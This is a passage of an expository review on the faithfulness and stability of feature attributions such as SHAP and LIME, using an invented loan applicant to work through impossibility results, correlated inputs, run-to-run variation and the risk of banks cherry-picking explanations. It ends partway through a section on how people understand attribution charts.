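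When a test removes an input, the model still needs a value in its place, and the replacement can create a case unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a researcher blacks out the most important parts of a photograph and the model changes its answer. Either the missing information or the unfamiliar black patches may have caused the change. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out that common tests don't check for this problem, and that some work much like the explanation methods they are supposed to evaluate. For example, a test that replaces inputs with their averages would probably give a higher score to a method that does the same.

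The value used to replace removed inputs can also change which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six methods varied with this value.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a deliberately wrong attribution method called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing tests. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), removal tests often distinguish poorly between valid and random attributions. These results come from image models, where removing part of the input is especially artificial. In tabular data, a replacement value may look ordinary, though it can still be inconsistent with the applicant's other details.

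*AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, uses a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher deletes the highest-ranked inputs from the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy is lost. Retraining avoids testing a model on data unlike its training data, but the new model is not the one the attributions describe. If a bank removed income, the new model might use postcode instead and lose hardly any accuracy. Income would then look unimportant, however heavily the original model relied on it.

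An explanation can also be perfectly faithful and still useless, for example if it only restates the model's score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) therefore sets a higher standard, under which an explanation must contain information that the prediction alone does not. In practice, one can apply a similar standard by choosing a question that someone wants answered and checking whether the attribution helps answer it.

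### Would a larger balance help?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat the reader of an attribution as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. For example, Alice might have to decide from the attribution alone whether the bank's model would raise or lower her score if her balance were larger.

Suppose a user reads a model's attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model. Her method can be judged by its specificity and sensitivity, as a medical test is. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case for each, so the method has to work for every model that fits either hypothesis.

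If Alice ignored the attribution and tossed a coin, she would get 0.5 for both. If she always kept the first idea, she would get 1 for specificity and 0 for sensitivity. However she guesses, the two add up to 1. The theorem is that reading a SHAP value can't improve on this:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

An invented example shows why. Alice has $3,000 in the bank, and the baseline applicant has $10,000 but is otherwise identical. The table gives the scores from four possible models.

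| Model | Score at $3,000 | Score at $4,000 | Score at $10,000 | SHAP value for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The SHAP value is the score at $3,000 minus the score at $10,000, because nothing else differs between the two applicants. The score at $4,000 doesn't enter the calculation. Alice therefore gets the same SHAP value under models A and B, although another $1,000 would help her under A and hurt her under B. If she sees −0.20 and decides with probability p that saving another $1,000 would help, she is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, which always add up to 1.

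A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the input raises the output. In Model D, for example, balance has a positive attribution, but a larger balance would lower the score.

This is true even of very simple models. In a linear model that penalises debt, an applicant with less debt than average gets a positive bar for debt, and more debt would obviously lower the score. Most people would read that chart correctly because they already know that debt counts against them. Often there is no such knowledge to fall back on. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model with one input, x:

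f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The model's input, x, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the model's average output 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and an attribution of +2. An output of 2 is the highest the model can produce, and any change to x would reduce it, but that person might well take the positive attribution to mean that a larger x would be better still.

### The theorem and its proof

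The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP is complete by design and is also linear. Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case, has both properties too. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

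There are also two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the applicant's value and the baseline includes something outside the range of changes that interests her. If Alice is thinking about changes of up to $1,000, one baseline applicant whose balance differs from hers by more than that would typically be enough. The second is that the set of possible models is flexible enough to include models that behave in any given way near Alice and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy this.

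The proof builds models like those in the table. Start with any curve for balances near Alice's, and choose any attribution. Continue the curve outside that range with a straight line. By completeness and linearity,

attribution = height of the curve at Alice's balance − average height of the curve over the baseline

Tilting the line changes the average without changing the model near Alice, so we can tilt it until the attribution has the chosen value. Doing this once with a rising curve and once with a falling one produces two models with the same attribution but opposite behaviour near her, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

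The same construction works with a flat curve in place of the falling one, so a SHAP value can't show whether the score responds to small changes in an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The Shapley values alone couldn't establish that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was false.

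The proof covers SHAP with independent draws, the version most software computes. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional draws but haven't proved one.

A worst-case result would matter less if the bad models were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using models of the form

f(x) = axⁿ − x

where a is a random number from a standard normal distribution. For a case at x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, take f(x) = x² − x and a baseline in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75. Yet the slope there is +1, so a slightly larger x would raise the output.

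### Tests on eight datasets

Models trained on real data might still avoid the theorem's worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone, and three were collections of small images.

For individual inputs in 20 test cases per dataset, they asked whether raising the input would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. They found the true answers by making 20 copies of the case, varying the input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and running the network on each copy. They then measured how well the attributions predicted these answers.

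SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two other gradient-based methods did much better on some tasks with tabular data, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing. These tests used a version of LIME that alters copies of the case by small random amounts. This suits questions about small changes better than LIME's standard software for tables, which varies the copies over broad ranges.

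These results count against using SHAP to advise people on small changes. They are less conclusive for banks, which often use boosted trees rather than neural networks. SHAP may also do better on larger changes. In the table of four models, −0.20 correctly gives the effect of the full drop from the baseline balance to Alice's. But when several inputs differ from the baseline, SHAP averages over the orders in which they could change. One of Ben's charts gave his income −0.45, though a high income would have raised his score by 0.6.

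### An input that matters but scores zero

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues argue that SHAP can mislead people about which inputs matter in the first place. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a model that has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

| | Second input = 1 | Second input = 0 |
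|---|---|---|
| First input = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First input = 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Changing the first input would raise the output to 1.5, but changing the second would have no effect, so it seems clear that only the first matters here.

SHAP gives the opposite answer. The average of the four outputs is 0.75, and there are two orders to consider:

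- First input first: learning that it is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, so it gets +0.25. The second input then adds nothing.
- Second input first: learning that it is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so it gets +0.5. The first input then lowers the output to 1, so it gets −0.25.

The first input's two contributions cancel out, so its average is 0. The second input's average is +0.25. The second input gets credit because it affects the output when the first input is 0, and SHAP averages over those cases too.

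Létoffé and colleagues call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output. A set is minimal if removing any input would lose the guarantee. In the example, the only such set contains just the first input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that SHAP can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, however many inputs there are. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model with the same fault whose output has no sudden jumps, so the problem isn't confined to yes-or-no models.

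Their repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), the value of a set of inputs. v(S) becomes 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the current output and 0 otherwise, replacing the expected output. In the example, this gives the first input 1 and the second 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same group, likewise traces the problem to the usual choice of v(S) rather than the Shapley value itself. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, offers other measures based on the Shapley value as possible replacements.

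Létoffé and colleagues compared their software, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how much the two tools' rankings of inputs overlapped, giving most weight to the top three inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, and it was below 0.5 on eight datasets. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools is too strong, given the result for irises. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only on a sample of cases.

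A low overlap is evidence against SHAP only if relevance is the right standard, and for Alice it may not be. The repaired scores are never negative, so they can't show her which inputs counted against her. If the model outputs a numerical score, someone also has to decide how much it can change and still count as the same output. But the two-input example does show that an input with a bar of zero can still play a part in a decision.

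### When inputs are related

Related inputs make it harder to decide what a faithful attribution would be. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* criticizes both common ways of filling in absent inputs.

When SHAP draws feature values independently, it can test the model on impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's output for them affects the SHAP values of real applicants, so two models could give the same output for every possible applicant and still have different SHAP values.

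Conditional draws avoid that problem, but the results depend on which inputs the analyst counts. With conditional draws, Ben's income got −0.39 and his debt got +0.17. Suppose the bank adds a postcode that matches income perfectly, and every applicant's score stays the same. The attributions become:

| Inputs counted | Income | Postcode | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | −0.39 | not counted | +0.17 | −0.22 |
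| Income, postcode and debt | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.14 | −0.22 |

The attribution for income shrinks by more than half, and even the one for debt changes, although the bank treats every applicant exactly as before. Income and postcode together get −0.36, which differs from what income got alone. A fairness audit could therefore reach a different figure for a sensitive input depending on whether the auditor also included its proxy.

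A correct attribution can also describe an accidental feature of the model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, but boosted trees give too much weight to one of a group of closely related inputs. If the bank's model happened to give postcode more weight than income, a large bar for postcode would describe that model correctly, but it wouldn't show that postcode predicted repayment better than income.

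*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects that SHAP and LIME give importance to inputs with no statistical relationship to the outcome. For example, if a thermometer reads too high in warm rooms, a good model for detecting fever would use the room's temperature to correct the reading, although room temperature alone reveals nothing about who is ill. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that both SHAP and LIME gave some importance to suppressors.

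The model uses the room's temperature, so an attribution chart that left it out would be wrong about the model. A doctor who sees room temperature on the chart might conclude that a good model is unreliable, but this seems to be a fault in how people interpret attributions rather than in their faithfulness.

### What LIME's coefficients measure

LIME escapes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem but has weaknesses of its own. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables. LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, but the multiplier can differ from one input to the next. In one experiment, the model had ten inputs but used only two:

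f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

LIME correctly gave eight of the ten inputs coefficients of about zero. But it gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model weights them equally. LIME's coefficient for an input is the model's weight times a multiplier, which depends partly on where the case lies within that input's range of values. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

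They then reduced the width of the neighbourhood from 1 to 0.53, and the coefficient for x₂ disappeared. An analyst could cause this by accident, or a bank could do it on purpose to hide an input. They also proved that LIME's fitted model generally gives the wrong output for the case it is explaining, even when the original model is linear.

Their later analysis of the standard software gives a simple formula for very wide neighbourhoods. With the usual four ranges per input,

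coefficient = 4/3 × (average output when the input is in the applicant's range − average output overall)

Suppose the average score is 0.3 for balances in the lowest range, 0.5 in the second, and 0.6 in each of the top two. The overall average is 0.5. An applicant in the second range gets a coefficient of zero for balance, although moving up one range would raise the score by 0.1 on average. So an input can make a difference even when its LIME coefficient or SHAP value is zero.

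Garreau and von Luxburg also found that if a model is a sum of several parts, LIME's explanation is the sum of the explanations for the parts, apart from random noise. Small changes to the model's output therefore can't change the explanation much. But LIME samples each input feature separately, so it ignores any relationships between them. It can also produce misleading artefacts on models built from decision trees.

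For text and images, the proofs about LIME mostly concern simple models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows much the same for linear models and simple shape detectors, and finds that for smooth models LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch of the image. Explaining simple models well is a sensible minimum requirement, but people use LIME because their models aren't simple.

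### In defence of attributions

Much of this criticism tests SHAP on a task it wasn't designed for. SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the input features, so it addresses why Alice scored 0.41 rather than the average. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if an input changed. SHAP can fail to predict that and still divide the gap correctly.

This is a good defence of the SHAP value as a quantity, but not of the way people use it. One reason for telling Alice which factors counted most was to help her improve her chances. If a bank gives her a chart for that purpose, it is fair to test whether the chart helps her do so.

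The worst case is also not necessarily typical. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* does not establish how common misleading models are, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate. Some evidence also favours SHAP. At BMW, replacing the highest-ranked inputs with random values markedly increased the model's errors. On the heart attack survey, KernelSHAP's ranking of the inputs largely matched the readable model's own. But these results concern which inputs matter across many cases. SHAP could be fairly good at identifying those inputs and still be poor at predicting how one person's score would change, as the experiments on eight datasets suggest.

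The theorem does not apply to some kinds of model. For example, if a model is linear and its inputs are independent, anyone who knows the applicant's value for an input and the average value can calculate the input's weight from its SHAP value, unless the two values are equal. They can then predict the effect of any change to that input.

Making a model additive isn't enough to qualify for the exception, because Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples are sums of separate curves. A developer would have to show Alice the curves, as an explainable boosting machine allows. The theorem as stated doesn't cover decision trees, which produce steps rather than straight lines, but a small tree could produce the scores of any of the four models in Alice's example.

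A bank could also build its model so that the score never falls as the balance rises. That would rule out models B, C and D, and a larger balance could never lower Alice's score. But the bank could tell her this without a SHAP chart.

### Models built to have known answers

Researchers can avoid guessing at a model's true reasons by building the model themselves. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this by adapting software testing, in which programmers write a small test for each thing a program should do. It pairs handcrafted models with datasets designed to test particular behaviours. Each tabular dataset supplies 1,000 evaluation cases with ten inputs, except one that adds ten "cancellation" inputs. The methods tested include KernelSHAP and two versions of LIME. Because each dataset has its own measure of success, a developer can see which behaviours a method handles badly, not just its average performance.

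Knowing a model completely doesn't always settle which attribution is right. A table of four numbers fully describes Létoffé and colleagues' two-input model, yet SHAP assigns its inputs 0 and 0.25, while nuSHAP assigns them 1 and 0. A benchmark's designer therefore has to choose a standard, and a method can score badly just because it follows a different one.

The way a benchmark processes attributions also limits what it can test. *AGOP-IxG* takes the absolute value of each attribution and rescales them to add up to 1 before comparing methods. This is reasonable for testing whether a method finds the important inputs. But reversing every sign wouldn't change a method's score, so a good score wouldn't show that Alice could trust the direction of a bar.

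Bilodeau and colleagues didn't need a correct attribution for their experiments on eight datasets. The user was asking how the output changed when an input changed, and the researchers could find that out without knowing the networks' reasons.

### Asking the model directly

The bank may not need the attribution if running the model can reveal the true answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. For very small changes to an input, the model's slope is enough, provided it has one. The slope doesn't help with decision trees. Their output is flat between steps, so the slope is accurate but almost always zero.

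For larger changes, they prove a guarantee for a simple method. To check whether an input affects the output, choose n random values within a distance δ of the current one and run the model on each. If the input has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm. If it changes the output by at least ε somewhere in that range, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose L is 1 and an auditor wants to detect an output change of 0.01 when the input moves by up to 0.05. Five runs would give a 92% chance of finding it.

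The number of runs needed grows very quickly when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the same test would need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. That is manageable for a loan model but could require too much computation for a large language model. The auditor also needs a value for L, which a decision tree doesn't have because its output jumps. For a single input, though, the auditor can read from the tree where the jumps occur and try one value between each adjacent pair.

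Alice's question is much easier to answer. The bank can keep her other details fixed, run the model with balances of $4,000, $5,000 and so on up to $15,000, and send her the twelve scores. These would show her whether saving more would help, how much she would need, and whether the score ever falls as the balance rises. The list would be faithful to the model because it consists of the model's own outputs.

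It would still answer only the question the bank asked. If saving more also changed Alice's other details, such as her debts, the bank would have to know how they are related and change those inputs too. Alice would also have to trust the bank, or an independent auditor, to choose realistic changes and report the results honestly.

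## Whether attributions stay the same across runs, settings and methods

Suppose Alice's bank explains her refusal on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the second chart ranks her income above her account balance. Any of five things could have changed overnight:

1. Random sampling: the software drew a different random sample.
2. The input: a clerk corrected Alice's balance by a few dollars.
3. The baseline: an analyst compared Alice with a different set of past applicants.
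4. The model: the bank retrained it.
5. The method: one analyst used SHAP and the next used LIME.

The fifth can change any chart. The other four don't affect every method equally:

| What changed | LIME | Sampled SHAP, such as KernelSHAP | Exact TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small change in an input | Only if the value moves into another of LIME's ranges | Yes | Only if the value crosses a branching point in a tree |
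| Baseline | Indirectly, because LIME takes its ranges from reference data | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Running the same explanation again

Besides sampling the sets of inputs, many KernelSHAP users save time by comparing the applicant with a random sample of past cases instead of the whole training data.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) mainly tested the effect of redrawing those past cases. They trained five types of model on four datasets, two of them about credit. They explained each prediction five times, drawing 100 new past cases for each run but keeping the model and the person the same. For one refusal in German lending data, the first run ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. A second run ranked three different factors highest, namely savings, checking account status and credit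 history.

That is an extreme case. With the same type of neural network, the same input ranked first in about 96% of runs on the German data. But on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers the figure was only 70%, and two runs had different top inputs 43% of the time. The sizes of the attributions barely changed, by the researchers' measure, but small changes can reorder the list when several inputs have attributions of similar size. Confident predictions didn't reliably have more stable explanations, so a bank can't avoid the problem by explaining only its clear-cut refusals.

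Suppose random error gives each bar in Alice's chart a standard deviation of 0.03, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Her balance (−0.20) would rank first in almost every run, but age (−0.04) would rank above income (−0.08) in about one run in six. Averaging 25 runs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.006 and make the order stable.

Random error is therefore the easiest kind of variation to fix, since it takes only more computing. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, or roughly ten seconds each. Repeating that 25 times for every customer would take a lot of computing, but doing so for one refused applicant who asks would take about four minutes.

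LIME's explanations usually vary more from run to run than SHAP's. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP's values were practically identical across runs. On the other two, with a random forest, LIME's ranking was at least as stable as SHAP's in only 36% and 16% of cases. SHAP looks more stable here than in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, probably because the baseline data stayed the same.

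LIME's stability also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured it on several datasets with two types of classifier, and the stability scores for the two types had a correlation of only about 0.43. A bank that finds LIME stable on one model would therefore need to test it again on another.

### Changing the baseline or the inputs

A chart can change with the baseline even when its values are calculated exactly, as Ben's two correct charts showed. The size of the change depends on how much the baselines differ. *RelShap* (2026) reports that using the training data rather than the full dataset as SHAP's baseline makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. A heavily skewed baseline can distort the explanation substantially.

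A baseline can also be too close to the applicant. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) examines baselines centred on the case to be explained. If the model is linear, such a baseline makes every attribution zero, because the comparison group's average feature values are the same as the applicant's. The bank would then have explained only why Alice's score matches the average for people like her.

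Some users replace the training data with a small set of typical cases chosen by K-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But it often moved the explanations further from those based on the full training data, which are probably what most users think they are getting. For a decision tree on the 45,000 borrowers, they compared the top three inputs with those from the full data. The difference exceeded a reference level taken from randomly shuffled rankings in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with ordinary random samples.

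A larger baseline is a safer way to get steadier results. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as many cases as possible, perhaps the whole training set. It also found that SHAP ranked the most and least important inputs more reliably than those in between.

How a developer prepares the data can also change the attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that converting a number into bands, as when a bank replaces exact ages with age groups, changes both SHAP and LIME attributions. LIME's local fit stayed almost constant while its attributions changed, so an analyst who relied on the fit as a warning would have missed the change.

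### Changing the applicant's details slightly

Uddin tested models that detect fraudulent card payments by adding random noise, equal to 1% of each input's standard deviation, to 139 of the 445 inputs. For a boosted-tree model explained with TreeSHAP, about two of the top ten inputs changed. For three neural networks, explained with a different method, the top ten hardly changed. So TreeSHAP can list different top inputs for nearly identical cases. The instability was milder in BMW's goodwill system, where the top two inputs were steady and the top five less so.

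This sensitivity may accurately reflect the model, because a tree's output changes in steps. If the model branches at $3,000 and Alice's balance goes from $2,999 to $3,001, the model treats her differently, and an attribution that stayed the same would be wrong. A fair test compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. Conti and colleagues describe an existing measure that does this.

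### Retraining the model

Banks retrain their models regularly, and training usually involves some randomness. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models to predict default, using data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. Each model had the same data and settings but a different random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws). The models performed about equally well, with areas under the curve between 0.774 and 0.781.

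For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each input across all the accounts and ranked the inputs by the total. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of inputs. Each input's total is the sum of its ranks across the models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two models rank three inputs identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If they rank the inputs in opposite orders, every total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

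The 100 models ranked the features very similarly, with a W of 0.9775. The account's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. An eight-month delay in April came last, in 79th place, in all 100.

Ranks in the middle varied much more. One input, which recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. W can still be high because inputs that stay near the top or bottom contribute most to S. Lin and Wang had also split each month's repayment status into many yes-or-no inputs. Some of these probably carry similar information, so the models could use one in place of another.

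Lin and Wang sensibly warn against relying on inputs with unstable ranks in letters to customers. But their rankings describe the whole portfolio, and a letter to Alice has to explain one decision. Uddin's fraud study offers some evidence about single cases. Uddin retrained the boosted trees with new seeds and compared the top 20 attributions for each transaction with the original ones. The rank correlations averaged about 0.93, which is reassuring, but the study covers only three versions of the model.

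Hwang and colleagues found that, on their two smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the baseline cases did, and that the reverse was generally true on their two larger ones.

### Using another method

Even two versions of SHAP can rank the same model's inputs differently. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) explained a neural network for transaction sequences with both DeepExplainer, a fast approximation designed for neural networks, and KernelExplainer, the SHAP software's name for KernelSHAP. On 200 transactions, the two input rankings had a correlation of 0.4889.

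A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if there is no overall relationship between them, so 0.49 means that inputs ranked high by one explainer tended loosely to be ranked high by the other. It isn't a percentage of agreement, so it doesn't mean, as Uddin and Aziz take it to, that the explainers agree on about half of the rankings. The comparison can't show which explainer was closer to the true Shapley values, but anyone who wants to check a SHAP chart needs to know which explainer produced it.

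The same study reports a W of 0.9912 for TreeSHAP on boosted trees and only 0.4962 for DeepExplainer on the neural network. These figures compare 30 random subsets of the transactions, so they measure whether different groups of cases produce the same overall ranking. A model that relies on different inputs for different people could get a low score even if every explanation were repeatable. In the later study, Uddin used a different explainer and tested each source of variation separately. The neural network's attributions no longer appeared unstable, and Uddin withdrew the earlier results for a system that combined the two models. The later study didn't repeat the comparison between DeepExplainer and KernelExplainer.

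Data scientists were already familiar with disagreement between methods several years ago. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were bothered when methods differed on which inputs mattered most, the order of those inputs or the direction of their effect. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost none expected the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

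Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets and found that they disagreed. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random error can't account for much of the disagreement. The methods disagreed more on German loan applications, which had 20 inputs, than on criminal defendants, which had seven. They disagreed even more on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

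In a separate study, 25 participants from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Common reasons for choosing one were that its method had stronger theory or was more recent (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

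Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition is particularly risky because it tends to discard the explanations that would reveal a fault in the model. Someone who expected a classifier to recognise wolves by their faces might have rejected the LIME explanation that correctly pointed to the snow. A direct test of the model would often show which explanation is correct. The survey is small and dates from 2022, so practice may have improved since.

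### When a difference counts against an explanation

If the bank reruns KernelSHAP on the same model with the same settings and gets a different main reason, the difference is measurement error, because the model hasn't changed. The bank shouldn't tell Alice that either input was the main reason until it has reduced that error.

A retrained model may rely on different features even when its decision is the same. The old model might have refused Alice because of her short employment, and the new one because of her account balance. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from diabetes data, in which a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions. SHAP explained the two models differently, even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Each explanation could be right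 about its own model. A method that gave the same explanation for every model would be stable, but it would be useless because it would ignore how the models differ.

To tell the two situations apart, the bank can explain each version of the model several times. If the charts for the old and new models differ much more than repeated charts for the same model do, the model has probably changed its reasons. That would clear the explanation method but might not help Alice. She could save for two years on the strength of a true explanation of a model the bank has since replaced. (Whether she could appeal because an equally accurate model would have accepted her is a question about accountability.)

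Changes of baseline or method are an intermediate case, since the two charts can differ and both be right. But the difference undermines a broad statement such as "your balance was the main reason", which suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the comparison.

### When the bank picks the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer debugging a model is in a cooperative situation and wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan would rather not send the applicant an explanation she could use to contest the decision.

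Bordt and colleagues point out that the bank controls the method, its settings, the model and the baseline data, and that each choice can change the result. They used four methods to explain one prediction from a boosted-tree model of people's incomes, and the resulting charts differed markedly. In another example, with two groups of people and two inputs, they compared a member of the first group with that group alone and then with everybody. Changing the baseline moved almost all the credit from one input to the other. Counterfactual explanations also leave room for choice, as Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each applicant in German credit data.

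The bank can take advantage of this without lying. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the model relies heavily on age. A chart made with reasonable settings leaves age out of the top three features 90% of the time if the model doesn't rely heavily on age, and 20% of the time if it does. If the bank had to use settings fixed in advance, a chart without age in the top three would raise the probability that the model doesn't rely heavily on age from 50% to 82%.

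Now suppose the bank can try ten combinations of settings and send whichever chart it likes. If the results are independent, the chance of finding a chart without age in the top three is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even when the model relies on age. When the model doesn't rely on age, the chance is almost 100%. The same chart now raises the probability that the model doesn't rely on age only from 50% to 53%. Real settings would give related results, so the chart would lose less of its value as evidence, but Alice can't tell how many charts the bank tried. A dishonest developer can even manipulate a biased model's explanations to look harmless.

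Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations like these are of very limited use in adversarial situations. They argue that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. If she can't run it, she has no way to check whether the explanations are related to the decisions.

This argument is persuasive against explanations that the bank chooses freely, but less so against attributions produced under rules set by someone else. Bordt and colleagues object that no method or setting is uniquely correct, so an examiner couldn't show that the bank had chosen wrongly. But a rule can prevent picking and choosing without being uniquely correct. Accounting rules, for example, stop a company from switching every year to the most flattering way of valuing its inventory, even though several ways are defensible. Rules for attributions would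 still leave the bank free to choose among equally accurate models, which is harder to police.

### Remedies

Before explaining any decisions, the bank can fix the method, baseline, number of samples and software version, and give reasons for its choices. It should apply the same settings to every applicant. Fixing the random seed as well lets other people reproduce a chart exactly, but it doesn't make the chart more accurate, because each run repeats the same random error. The bank should therefore also try other seeds.

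Next, it should report how much the result varies. Hwang and colleagues recommend giving the spread of results over repeated runs instead of a single chart. Conti and colleagues offer a way to decide how much of a ranking to trust. They run the explanation many times, draw a curve of the results for each input, and measure the distance between two inputs' curves:

distance = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under at least one curve)

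The distance is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. The trustworthy part of the ranking is the longest list from the top in which every pair of inputs is at least a chosen distance apart.

With a standard deviation of 0.03 for each bar in Alice's chart, the distance is about 0.98 between balance and income and 0.66 between income and age. If the bank required a distance of at least 0.9, the rule would accept a list of balance and then income. It would do so even though age would rank second instead of income in one run out of six, because the rule compares only inputs already on the list. The bank should also compare the last input on the list with the next one down. Here it could tell Alice that her balance counted most and that her income and age also counted against her, without ranking those two.

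Repeated runs reveal only random error, so an independent auditor should also recompute the explanation. The auditor would need the version of the model that scored Alice, so the bank would have to keep old versions after retraining. The auditor could first reproduce the bank's chart to check that the bank reported it honestly, then try other reasonable baselines and methods chosen without the bank's involvement. If Alice's balance ranked first every time, the bank's main reason wouldn't be just a result of the settings it chose. Otherwise, the auditor would have to test the model directly.

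## Whether the people concerned understand attributions

A chart that describes the model faithfully and stays the same from run to run can still mislead Alice if she draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have tested attributions on laypeople, doctors, nurses and data scientists. Their results look contradictory until one separates four things they measure:

| Measure | How a researcher might test it on Alice |
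|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask whether the chart is clear and helpful. |
| Reading it correctly | Ask which input lowered her score most. |
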